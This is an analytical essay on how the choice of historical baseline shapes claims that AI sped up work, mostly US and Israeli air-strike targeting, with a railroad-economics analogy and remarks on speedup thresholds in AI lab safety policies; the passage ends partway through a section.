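# Choosing historical baselines when claiming that AI accelerated some activity

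## What a claim of acceleration compares

An acceleration claim is a statement that AI made an activity faster, or increased how much of it people do in a given time. Every such claim compares the rate with AI to a baseline rate, which people often leave unstated. The baseline may come from an old record, a present-day comparison group or a guess.

In the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, the US struck more than 1,000 targets with help from Maven Smart System, a Pentagon software platform that uses AI to find targets and match them to weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both start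 from roughly the same count of targets, so the first comparison implies a baseline of around 100 targets a day and the second a little under 500.

### The parts of a claim

An acceleration claim has five parts: the activity, the unit counted, the observed rate, the baseline, and the share of the difference that the speaker credits to AI. In the CSIS version, the activity is striking from the air, the unit is a target struck, and the observed rate is 1,000 or more in a day. The baseline is the capacity of an earlier era, for which CSIS gives no source. The wording suggests that the platform accounts for the whole difference.

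Changing any part of the comparison changes the claim. *America's Warriors Are Obliterating Iranian Terror Regime with Unrelenting Force* (White House, 2026) quotes a claim from a Pentagon briefing that the operation had delivered "twice the air power" of 2003. Air power could mean sorties, aircraft or tonnage of bombs, and none of these converts into a number of targets struck.

Speakers most easily skip the question of how much of an increase to credit to AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the Middle East, called the first 24 hours of strikes on Iran "nearly double the scale" of the first day of the Iraq war in 2003, according to The Times of Israel's *US says it has bombed over 2000 targets in Iran*. He also described the largest buildup of firepower in the region in a generation. More aircraft and missiles would have raised the number of targets hit even without AI. The buildup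 is a confounder, something that changed along with AI use and could explain part of the result.

### Speedup, throughput, latency and uplift

Speedup is the old time divided by the new time for the same task, or the new rate divided by the old one. A speedup of 1 means no change. Throughput is the number of units completed in a given time, and latency is how long one unit takes from start to finish.

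Throughput can rise while latency stays the same. Suppose a team needs ten days to prepare one target file. Ten such teams working in parallel average one file a day, ten times the throughput of one team, but each new file still takes ten days. The Iran strikes were somewhat like this. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described them as the culmination of "months and in some cases years" of planning against the targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. A thousand strikes in a day is therefore weak evidence about the time between first sighting a target and striking it.

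Results can also be stated as changes in time or changes in speed, which are easy to confuse. If a task takes 18% less time, it takes 0.82 of the old time, so people do it 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22, times as fast. If it takes 19% longer, they do it at 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84, of the old speed.

| Result as stated | New time ÷ old time | Speedup | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% more time | 1.19 | 0.84 | 16% less |
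| 18% less time | 0.82 | 1.22 | 22% more |
| Half the time | 0.50 | 2 | 100% more |
| One fifth of the time | 0.20 | 5 | 400% more |
| 90% less time | 0.10 | 10 | 900% more |

Large speedups look similar when expressed as percentages of time saved. Increasing the time saved from 90% to 99% raises the speedup from 10-fold to 100-fold.

Averaging speedups across tasks can also suggest a gain when no time was saved overall. If AI shortens one task by 18% and lengthens an equally long one by 19%, the total time rises by half a percent, but the average speedup (old time divided by new time) is 1.03.

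Multiplying two speedups does not always give the combined speedup. CSIS reports an anonymous US intelligence official's view that language models raise targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The combined speedup is fiftyfold if the baseline for the fivefold figure is work that already used computer vision, but unknown if the baseline for both figures is unaided analysts.

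Uplift is narrower than any of these. It is the part of a change in performance that access to AI caused, so estimating it requires knowing what would have happened without that access.

### Three baselines and one counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period if people had not used AI and everything else had been the same. Nobody can observe it, so a baseline is used as a substitute. Three common baselines are the rate in an earlier period, the pre-AI trend extended to the present, and the current rate among similar people doing similar work without AI.

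Different baselines can give quite different speedups. Imagine an office that closed 100 cases a month in 2022, when its output was growing by 10% a year, and that closes 200 a month in 2026 with AI. The speedup is 2 compared with its 2022 output. It is 1.37 compared with the 146 or so cases a month the office would have reached if its earlier growth had continued. It is 1.25 compared with a sister office that never adopted AI and now closes 160 a month. If the sister office is a good guide to what would have happened without AI, then AI caused 40 of the 100 extra cases.

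Each stand-in rests on an assumption. The earlier period works only if nothing else that matters has changed since. Carrying the trend forward allows for change already under way, but assumes that it would have kept its pace. The sister office has lived through the same four years, so it needs neither assumption, though its cases may be harder or its staff greener. (A randomised trial, which hands out access to AI by lot, is the usual remedy for that.)

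In the counterfactual, people without AI would use the next-best thing they had, perhaps older software, a search engine, or more staff. Comparing AI with nothing measures the value of getting the work done at all, which is nearly always larger than the value AI added.

### Railroads against canals and wagons

Robert Fogel argued in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), and again in a 1964 book, that the amount of freight railroads took from boats is little evidence of how much they contributed to growth. If two services are close substitutes, a small difference in price is enough to move most of the traffic. Boats carried six times as much freight as railroads in 1851–52, and by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. This change had been the evidence for the prevailing view that American growth in the nineteenth century depended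 on railroads.

Fogel measured the "social saving," the difference between what it cost to ship goods in 1890 and what it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same places without railroads. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, writes it as (old unit cost − new unit cost) × quantity, where the quantity is what was shipped with the new technology.

The estimated saving from railroads depends heavily on what would have carried the goods instead. Leunig reports that Fogel's data imply a saving of more than a third of national income if wagons were the only alternative. The saving on farm goods moving between regions was about 1% if canals and rivers were also available. These two figures may not cover the same traffic, but Fogel's later upper limit for all freight, 4.7% of gross national product, is still about a seventh of the wagon figure.

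Fogel's calculation of the 1% shows how much work it takes to construct a fair alternative. Water rates were lower than rail rates, so on rates alone, shipping by rail cost $38 million more. He then added the costs of water transport that the rates left out: $6 million for cargo lost on the water, $16 million for transfers between vessels, $20 million for wagon haulage to towns away from the water, and $18 million for canal and river works that taxpayers had paid for. He reasoned that merchants could have coped with slowness and winter ice, which earlier writers had treated as decisive, by holding larger stocks, equal to half a year's shipments, at $48 million a year in interest and storage. This put the railroads' net saving at $70 million in an economy of about $12 billion, or 0.6%, which he reported as about 1%.

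Robert Fogel estimated that a loss of 1% would have held the economy back by about three months. In a review of Fogel's 1964 book, the economic historian Lance Davis gives three months as the delay from never having had railroads at all. But the book's upper limit for that loss is 4.7%, which at three months for each 1% is a delay of 14 months. The three-month figure covers only one part of the freight.

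The calculation has a known upward bias because it holds the quantity fixed, although people would have shipped less at wagon or canal prices. Leunig calculates that if the price falls tenfold and each 1% off the price raises demand by about 1%, the true gain to buyers is only 26% of the social saving. The same bias affects any estimate that multiplies an AI system's total output by the hours people would have needed per unit, since nobody would have paid for all of those hours.

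The main objection to Fogel is that he underestimated the benefit of railroads, because he held the rest of the economy fixed and so left out what cheap transport did to it. The economist Paul David argued in 1969 that large-scale manufacturing, which needs distant customers, could make the benefit ten times larger, though Leunig notes that David named no such industries. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) estimated the benefit in *Growth Off the Rails*, using county records from the census of manufactures. They reason that many American firms were producing less than was efficient, for example because they could not borrow. When railroads led such firms to expand, the value of the extra output exceeded the cost of making it, and Fogel's calculation omits that difference.

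They estimate that US productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower without railroads, holding the population at its actual level. This loss is in addition to Fogel's 2.7% for farm freight, so the total is about three times his estimate. When they also let the population be smaller, because fewer immigrants might have come to a poorer country, the estimated loss rises to 27%.

Fogel thought people could have dug more canals if there had been no railroads, and he mapped 5,000 miles of them. He estimated that they would have offset 30% of the loss in local farm trade. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, traced the cheapest freight routes between counties and estimated that the canals would have offset 13% of the loss to agriculture. The canals offset an even smaller share in the wider model in Hornbeck (2025), *Amplified Gains from Transportation*,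 which estimates a loss of 24% of GDP with them and 27% without them.

Fogel's critics ask the same question and keep his canals in the comparison, but they dispute how much of the America of 1890 can be held fixed when the railroads are removed. For a claim about one team and one task, the assumption that everything else stays the same is harmless, and Fogel's kind of comparison is the right one. That assumption is much less safe for a technology that changes how many people do the work, where they do it, or whether anyone attempts it.

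### Where the ratios end up

Other people use these ratios in their own calculations. For example, if a forecaster expects a problem to take ten more years without AI and divides that by the claimed speedup, a tenfold speedup gives one year and a twofold speedup gives five.

Procurement is exposed to the same problem. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's fiscal year 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and a companion system. Whether that is a good price depends partly on whether the platform increased capacity tenfold, twofold or less. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department relies on its vendors' benchmarks and has no independent benchmarking.

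AI companies have begun to specify baselines in their risk assessments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same year. For the harder case of novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT appeared between those two years, so the baselines are not interchangeable. A fixed date has a clear advantage over comparing each model with its immediate predecessor, since a long series of small increases in risk could add up to a large danger without any single increase seeming significant.

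Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are themselves defined as speedups. In OpenAI's framework, the "Critical" level includes achieving a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies a 2024 baseline of 20 weeks. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can measure this threshold as written and that it would trigger too late. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework as models approached or reached its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

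Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The doubling must hold against two baselines, the rate the company would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the change. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, so doubling the rate, which fits two years' progress into one, multiplies it by 81.

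An earlier version of the policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic (2026) changed the text in April to make clear that it meant the rate of progress. The two differ because researchers who get twice as much done may still need the same computing power and the same months of training runs.

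## The choice of earlier period: air strikes in Gaza and Iran

Several Israeli officers and officials have given figures for how much faster AI made the production of bombing targets. Their figures imply speedups from 6-fold to almost 3,000-fold, though all concern the same military and roughly the same change of method. Much of that range comes from the choice of reference period, the past period used as the historical baseline.

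The change began in 2019, when Israeli military intelligence set up a centre to produce targets with AI. Its best-known system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends targets to a human analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. A target here is an entry in a "target bank", a list of vetted places and people that the military could strike. It counts as produced even if the military never strikes it.

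### Targets produced

In November 2022 Aviv Kochavi, then Israel's chief of staff, said the military now produced a year's worth of targets in "a month or two, depending on the arena", according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*. That range implies a speedup of 6 to 12 times, but the headline includes only the one-month figure, which gives 12.

The following year, after retiring, Kochavi used a different comparison. In Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he recalls that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 11-day war of May 2021 the new unit produced 100 a day. At that rate, it would produce 36,500 a year, 730 times as many.

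Other insiders give figures both within and outside this range. The unit told The Jerusalem Post (2023) that it used to find and approve 10 targets in 10 days and now managed about 100 in the same time. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, said in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that the Gospel and related systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. A former senior officer later told The Jerusalem Post that "some days" brought 400 new targets, compared with 50 to 100 in all of 2009.

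| Who gave the figures | Before | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, 2022 | A year's targets in 12 months | The same number in 1 to 2 months | 6 to 12 |
| The target unit, 2023 | 10 in 10 days | 100 in 10 days | 10 |
| Mimran, 2023 | 50 to 100 in 300 days | 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 120 |
| Kochavi, 2023 | 50 in a year | 100 in a day | 730 |
| Former senior officer | 50 to 100 in a year | 400 on some days | 1,460 to 2,920 |

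The two highest results compare a whole year, most of it quiet, with days of war, while the two lowest compare routine work with routine work. In a war, the military points all its surveillance at one small territory, its analysts work around the clock, and the enemy reveals its positions by firing from them. All of this would raise the number of new targets per day even without AI. The former officer's figure is skewed further because it uses only the most productive days of the war. Mimran's may have the same problem, since press reports credit the Gospel with about 200 targets in the 11 days of fighting in 2021, almost exactly his second rate. He also doesn't say how many staff worked with the new system, so his ratio doesn't measure the speedup per officer.

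Kochavi's figure of 50 targets a year may not be typical even of quiet years. The Ynet interview quotes him as saying "in the past, we would produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year". +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, translates this as "there were times in Gaza when we would create 50 targets per year", which could refer only to the years with the fewest targets.

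Israel struck 3,400 targets in Gaza in 22 days in the war that began in December 2008. At 50 a year, a list that long would take 68 years to build, and a list for the 2014 war, with at least 5,266 targets, would take more than a century. So most of the targets the air force struck before AI must have come from another source, or the word "target" covers different things. Both are likely. The Jerusalem Post explains that peacetime entries in the bank are usually command centres, lookout posts, and places where armed groups make or store weapons, while fighters who reveal themselves by firing rockets add further targets once a war starts. A baseline of 50 a year leaves out these wartime targets.

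The unit also told The Jerusalem Post that the time needed to build the case against a new target had fallen from 24 hours to three minutes. That is a 480-fold reduction for one step, while reported throughput rose tenfold. The gap suggests that other steps, such as checking and approval, took up much of the time and sped up far less.

Even the tenfold increase was not all due to AI. In 2019 the unit also brought together 200 trained specialists who had worked at scattered sites and, by the newspaper's account, sometimes withheld information from one another. The newspaper adds that Israel has far more satellites and drones than it did twenty years ago, though Kochavi said in 2022 that the centre had needed almost no new sensors. The earlier analysts did not work unaided either. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that militaries have used computers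 to process targeting intelligence for decades. Israeli intelligence began mining large datasets in 2010, so anyone who uses a 2009 baseline also credits AI with the gains from that change.

### Targets struck

Strikes are easier to compare across wars than entries on a list, because the Israeli military announced totals for each war. +972 Magazine collected these totals, and dividing each by the number of days in the war gives a daily rate.

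| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day | Speedup of late 2023 over this war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 | 2.8 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 187 | 2.3 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| 2021 (with AI) | 1,500 | 11 | 136 | 3.1 |
| 2023, to 10 November (with AI) | 15,000 | 35 | 429 | 1 |

AI made no visible difference to the daily rate of air strikes in 2021, which was slightly higher than in 2014 and lower than in 2008 and 2012. In late 2023 the rate was two to four times that of any earlier war, a large increase but far less than 730 times.

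The length of the period also matters here, because air campaigns tend to start fast and slow down. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days of the 2023 war, or 537 a day. Brumfiel reports more than 22,000 by 14 December, or about 320 a day. Breaking Defense's *Israeli Air Force struck 31,000 targets in four months of war* (2024) gives 29,000 in Gaza by 20 February 2024, or 213 a day. These rates are speedups of 2.9, 1.7 and 1.1 over the 187 a day of 2012. The 2012 war lasted only eight days, so the fair comparison is with the opening days of 2023. Comparing the other wars with similarly long periods of the 2023 war gives speedups of around three or four.

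Comparing totals is worse, since it makes a longer war look like a faster one. Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* reports roughly 25,000 targets in the first two months of the war in Gaza, "more than four times as many as in previous wars". Those earlier wars lasted between eight and 51 days.

The rate of strikes rose about threefold between 2021 and late 2023. It is harder to say how much of that increase to credit to AI, because Israel changed what it was willing to hit. On the afternoon of 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, a senior command authorised mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of targets, including lower-priority operatives whom the military had not treated as high-value in earlier fighting. Ynet reported this, citing a New York Times investigation.

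The announced figures give a rough estimate of how much of the increase came from striking more "power targets", the military's category for high-rises and public buildings. The military put 1,329 of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days in this category, whereas Israel struck nine power targets in 2021. +972 Magazine's intelligence sources said these buildings were hit mainly to put pressure on civilians, while the air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. Without power targets, the opening rate in 2023 falls from 537 to 272 a day, which is twice the 2021 rate instead of nearly four times. AI may have helped to find some of the buildings, but tower blocks are easy to find, and striking so many was a policy decision.

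### How production could jump while strikes did not

Analysts add targets to a target bank, and air crews draw on it. As long as the bank has targets left, the number of strikes in a day depends on aircraft, munitions and orders. Producing targets faster therefore affects the daily rate of strikes only when the bank would otherwise be empty.

Suppose a military starts a war with 3,000 targets and strikes 136 a day, as Israel did in 2021. The list lasts for 3,000 ÷ (136 − new targets per day). With 50 new targets a year, or about 0.14 a day, it lasts 22 days. With 100 new targets a day, it lasts 83 days. Production has risen 730-fold, but the daily rate of strikes is unchanged, and the war can go on for nearly four times as long before the list runs out. An 11-day war uses only about 1,500 targets, so the list would not run out at either rate of production.

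The actual 2021 war fits this picture fairly well. Kochavi said the air force attacked half of each day's 100 new targets, which would be 550 over 11 days, or 37% of the 1,500 it struck. Brumfiel reports that about 200 came from the Gospel, or 13%. The Washington Post, citing a talk by a commander from Israel's signals intelligence unit, reports that 450 were struck with the help of data science, or 30%. The three counts probably cover different sets of software, but by any of them, most of the targets came from elsewhere.

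These accounts also leave some doubt about how many targets the target bank held. By Kochavi's figures, the unit added 100 targets a day while the air force struck 136, so the bank was shrinking. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after ten days in 2021, as it had after three weeks in 2014. That is hard to reconcile with the unit's statement to The Jerusalem Post that its bank could now double during a war. The unit may have improved between 2021 and 2023, or the sources may have had a stricter idea of military value.

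Reports of the same number sometimes blur the difference between targets produced and targets struck. On 2 November 2023 the Israeli military announced a total of 12,000 targets in Gaza. Ynet's *Seek and destroy* calls them "identified" in its headline, Just Security calls them "completed", and The Washington Post writes that the Gospel helped the military bomb them. The Post's wording would mean 12,000 strikes, while Ynet's would mean 6,000 if the air force struck half of the targets the unit identified, as Kochavi said of 2021.

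### A thousand targets in Iran

The first day's 1,000 US targets in Iran have been described as ten times what was possible before Maven and about double the number at the opening of the invasion of Iraq. Both comparisons can be tested against a record from 2003.

*The Iraq War* (Cordesman, 2003), a chronology from the month after the invasion began, reports that in the 24 hours from 1 pm Washington time on 21 March, US and allied forces launched 600 cruise missiles and flew 700 strike sorties against "about 1,000 targets, aka aim-points". An aim point is the spot at which a crew directs a weapon, and one large building can have several. The chronology also describes the attack as aimed at "several hundred military targets". DW's *Baghdad Feels the Power of 'Shock and Awe'* (2003) reports a plan to hit several hundred targets with as many as 1,500 bombs and missiles.

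The pace was therefore about the same as in 2003 when counted in aim points, and 2 to 3.3 times as fast when counted in targets, if "several hundred" means 300 to 500. "Nearly double" and "more than double" fit the count of targets reasonably well, but "tenfold" doesn't fit either count.

The right unit depends on what the US meant by a target in 2026. According to Israel National News, Admiral Cooper said his forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in less than 100 hours. At about one weapon per target, these targets look more like the aim points of 2003 than whole installations. If so, the bombing on the first day in Iran was no faster than on the heaviest day in Iraq 23 years earlier. But the 2003 numbers are rough. Cordesman's entries for the night give both 1,500 and 3,000 sorties, and the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003) gives nearly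 2,000, about half of them strikes.

Even the choice of day within a war changes the apparent speedup. The war in Iraq began on 19–20 March with a few limited strikes, and the heavy bombing came on 21 March. In the 24 hours that began on 22 March, the number of aim points fell to about 500. Using the war's first day as the baseline would give a very large speedup, while using 22 March would give a twofold one.

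The tenfold claim may come from the tenfold gain in preparing targets that CSIS credits to computer vision. That gain could be real even if the number of targets a military can strike in a day has not changed.

The baselines below all come from published counts, and each of them has been, or easily could be, the "before" in a news story.

| Baseline | Targets per day | Speedup of 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
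| Israel in Lebanon, first day of heavy strikes, September 2024 | 1,600 | 0.6 |
| Iraq, 21–22 March 2003, aim points | about 1,000 | 1 |
| Iraq, same day, "several hundred" targets | 300 to 500 | 2 to 3.3 |
| US in Iran after day 10, 2026 | 300 to 500 | 2 to 3.3 |
| Israel in Gaza, first 35 days, 2023 | 429 | 2.3 |
| Iraq, opening strikes, 1991 | 150 | 6.7 |
| US in Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | 19 | 52 |
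| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | about 17 | about 60 |

Yemen is the baseline that least supports crediting AI with the pace. US Central Command was already using Maven in 2024, and in 2025 it struck a little over 1,000 targets in Yemen in 52 days. A 52-fold difference in pace between two campaigns by the same command, both after Maven arrived, has to come mostly from the campaigns' size and aims. Israel's strikes on Iran show a similar difference in pace. Israel declared 900 targets struck in the 12-day war of June 2025, or 75 a day, and 500 on the first day alone in 2026.

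The Islamic State campaign has the opposite weakness as a baseline. Its rate is a six-month average, while the rate for Iran is for a single day, and the busiest day of a campaign is always above its average. The US averaged about 342 targets a day in Iran over 38 days, based on the White House total of more than 13,000 reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). When averages are compared, the rate in Iran was about 20 times the rate in the Islamic State campaign, rather than 60 times. Part of that increase still comes from bombing a state, with its bases and factories, instead of hunting an armed group.

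### The Airwars comparison

Most of the counts for other campaigns come from *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) by Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm in war. Airwars concluded that the Iran campaign hit more targets per day in its first days than any other US or Israeli campaign in recent decades.

Airwars used figures announced by the militaries. The US said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Israel reported 500 for its first day and only partial figures afterwards, so Airwars assumed that Israel had kept up 500 a day, since its rate of fire had held roughly steady. That made about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours, or 1,000 a day for the two countries together. For Gaza, Airwars divided the 11,000 targets that Israel had announced by 1 November 2023 by 23 days to get 478 a day. About 25 days had passed by then, which would give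 440 a day.

Airwars warns that such comparisons are "often imperfect", because militaries release different amounts and kinds of information. Some report targets, while others report strikes or munitions, and there is no standard ratio for converting between them. Israel reported all three in the first week of the Iran war.

A bigger problem with using the result as evidence about AI is that it compares the combined strikes of two air forces with those of one. The US alone struck about 500 targets a day in those four days, while Israel struck 537 a day in the first five days in Gaza. Neither country set a record on its own. Airwars says that the exact role of AI in US targeting is unclear, but that the pace makes a role likely.

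### What else set the pace

The US had the same AI system throughout the campaign in Iran, but its rate of strikes varied more than threefold. It carried out about 1,000 strikes on the first day and took about three more days to reach 2,000, a rate of around 330 a day. By day 10 the total had passed 5,000, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*, so the rate had risen to about 500 a day. From then until day 38 it averaged a little under 300.

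CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* attributes these swings almost entirely to factors other than AI. On the first day, US forces worked through a target list that Central Command had maintained for years. The pace then eased, probably because planners were saving long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. It rose between days 7 and 10, once strikes had worn down Iran's air defences and aircraft could fly close enough to drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000. After that, aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The number of aircraft also mattered. Cooper counted 200 fighters and two aircraft carriers in the operation.

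Israel's strikes on 1,600 targets in Lebanon in one day also relied on preparation. The Jerusalem Post reported a year earlier that Israel's target bank for Lebanon had grown from hundreds of entries to thousands. AI had helped to fill it, so AI may have contributed to that day's total through work done in the preceding years. Later that week, the daily number of targets fell to 280. Airwars notes that Lebanon borders Israel, which makes strikes there far easier to supply than strikes on Iran.

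CSIS's last explanation concerns AI more directly. CSIS thinks the US was probably adding targets more slowly after day 10 because it had exhausted the original list, and new targets take time to identify, validate and turn into a plan of attack. Faster production of targets should help most at this stage.

### Keeping up the pace when the list runs out

The case that AI accelerated strikes is much stronger here than for the first day of a war. According to The Washington Post, two people familiar with the operation said that Israel's target bank ran low after the first wave of bombing in 2023, and that the Gospel refilled it quickly enough for the campaign to continue without interruption. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) relays a similar account from the New York Times investigation.

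The strike counts are consistent with this. +972 Magazine's sources said that in the earlier wars the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of worthwhile ones after ten days to three weeks, which is at most 4,200 targets. In 2023 it passed that number on about the ninth day. It struck 537 targets a day in the opening phase, then another 12,300 from day 6 to day 35, or about 410 a day. If the target bank had lasted no longer than the earlier ones, the daily rate should have fallen much more steeply.

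The looser rules of 2023 would also have lengthened the list, and their effect is hard to separate from AI's because each made the other more useful. Permission to bomb the homes of junior fighters yields few strikes if nobody knows where they live. The Jerusalem Post reported before the war that the unit could now pursue low-level individuals it would previously have ignored as not worth the effort. But a system that locates thousands of junior fighters adds little if the rules forbid striking them. There may be no single right way to divide the increase between AI and policy, since removing either could remove most of it.

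Some of the speed came from checking targets less. Lavender is a program that scores how likely a person is to be a militant. Analysts had needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm that someone it flagged was a militant. The Washington Post reports that the military cut this to one at the start of the war, and that some soldiers skipped the step. Requiring less confirmation would speed up approvals with or without AI, and the extra targets are not equivalent to the earlier ones because they were checked less.

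Ground fighting also supplied targets. Up to February 2024, troops in the field called in 7,000 of the air force's strikes in Gaza, about a quarter of the total, in response to immediate threats or urgent requests. Finding targets this way does not require AI. On 24 March 2003, coalition aircraft flew more than 800 strike sorties over Iraq, only 200 of them against preplanned targets (Garamone, 2003, *Coalition aircraft flew more than 1,500 sorties over Iraq*). The rest were against targets that emerged during the fighting.

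The pace in Gaza eventually dropped. Subtracting the 15,000 targets announced by mid-November from the 29,000 struck by 20 February leaves 14,000 in about 100 days, or 140 a day, roughly the rate of 2021. (The two counts may not cover quite the same strikes, and the period includes a week's truce.) Israel Hayom's summary gives about 30,000 munitions for the first seven weeks, more than for the next eight months. If AI was still supplying plenty of targets, some other step had begun to limit the pace of strikes. There are hints of the same thing for the US. Kane and Chaudhry report Project Maven's statement that targeting has reached 5,000 targets in a single day. At that rate, the targets for the whole 38-day campaign in Iran would have taken less than three days to produce.

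AI probably helped Israel keep up its pace through October and early November 2023, but the published numbers don't show by how much. The evidence for Iran is thinner because nobody outside the US military knows how long the original target list was. AI had little to add if the list already held 12,000 targets, but if it held 3,000, most of the 13,000 came from new work during the war, at around 260 a day.

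Better data could settle much of this. The most useful would be a daily count of the targets on the list, showing when each was added and whether an analyst, software or troops in the field had proposed it. Just Security urges governments to ask Israel how many targets the Gospel generates per day and what share the military approves. Those figures would help if they came with the approval rules in force at the time. A record of aircraft that were ready to fly but had no approved target would be more direct evidence. If many stood idle in the third week of the 2014 war and few did in the third week of the 2023 war, then a shortage of targets had limited the earlier campaign and no longer limited the later one. The remaining step would be to ask analysts how many of a sample of the targets added in 2023 they could have found in the same number of days, using the old methods and the new rules.

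## Matching the task and the staff: twenty people against two thousand

Some acceleration claims count people instead of hours. The best known is that about 20 US soldiers using Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. If both groups did the same work in the same time, each soldier with Maven did the work of about 100 people in 2003.

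### How the wording changed

The claim goes back to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with software companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers in these exercises look for targets, check that they are lawful, rank them and assign them to units, which eventually fire live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

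Probasco wrote that the corps had shown it could "match the performance" of the time-critical targeting cell of 2003, which she said was widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the older cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She gives no source for the 2,000 and doesn't say whether the corps matched the cell on targets per day, minutes per target or some other measure. Her subject was contracts and leadership, and she considered the details of a system in active use unsuitable for publication. The corps was a partner in the research and supplied some of the data.

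The wording had already changed by the end of that month. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* (2024) said the corps had managed "the same workload with 20 soldiers". That is a stronger claim, because a team can match another's speed on each target while handling far fewer targets.

In 2026 CSIS quoted Probasco's passage in full and called it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains. CSET's own *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) goes further, stating that 20 people accomplished "targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel" and citing only the 2024 report for it. It also uses "20 do the work of 2,000" as a benchmark for what AI might do elsewhere in the military. It dates the achievement to 2022, whereas CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

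### Who the 2,000 were

The closest match in the public record is in *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a set of statistics that U.S. Air Force staff compiled as the invasion ended. It lists 1,966 people at the Combined Air Operations Center in Saudi Arabia on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. But that was the staff of the whole center, which ran the entire air war.

Over the 720 hours the statistics cover, the air forces flew 41,404 sorties and struck 19,898 aim points (the sum of five categories). The centre's staff had to plan these flights, keep them apart in the air, arrange refuelling and organise rescues. Time-sensitive targeting, the Air Force's name for striking important targets before they could disappear, accounted for 156 missions. Another 686 missions used the same tools against "dynamic" targets, which were mobile or otherwise important but fell outside the strict definition.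 The two kinds total 842 missions, or about 28 a day. One mission can hit several aim points, so their share of all strikes is uncertain, but quick-reaction strikes were a small part of the centre's work.

The team that handled them was small too. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the war, describes a "25-person team". The military news site StrategyPage (2003) adds that the team was on duty around the clock, so 25 may be the size of one shift, in which case the full team would be 50 people with two shifts or 75 with three.

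The 2,000 is therefore probably the headcount of the whole centre. This inference rests on the closeness of the two numbers and on Probasco's phrase "benefitted from", which would suit a small cell inside a large organisation. But 1,966 is not "more than two thousand". The centre may have grown after 21 March, or Probasco may have rounded loosely. The inference would be refuted by a staff list showing that more than 2,000 people worked on time-sensitive targets, or by an explanation from the corps that the figure included, say, intelligence analysts in the United States.

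Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give a reason to doubt that 20 soldiers replaced the centre. They write that planning air strikes is significantly more complex than planning the Army's artillery and missile fire, because each aircraft needs a crew, suitable weapons, fuel from a tanker and often an escort. The standard planning cycle takes 72 hours. One of them saw how much this frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, when he wanted to move existing targets up the list. They found no AI system that manages the whole cycle today, and they propose building one. If the 2,000 were the centre's staff, they are proposing that a future system do much of the work that their opening paragraph credits to 20 soldiers in 2022.

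### What a like-for-like comparison needs

Six things would have to match, or be adjusted for, before the ratio of staff could measure what AI contributed.

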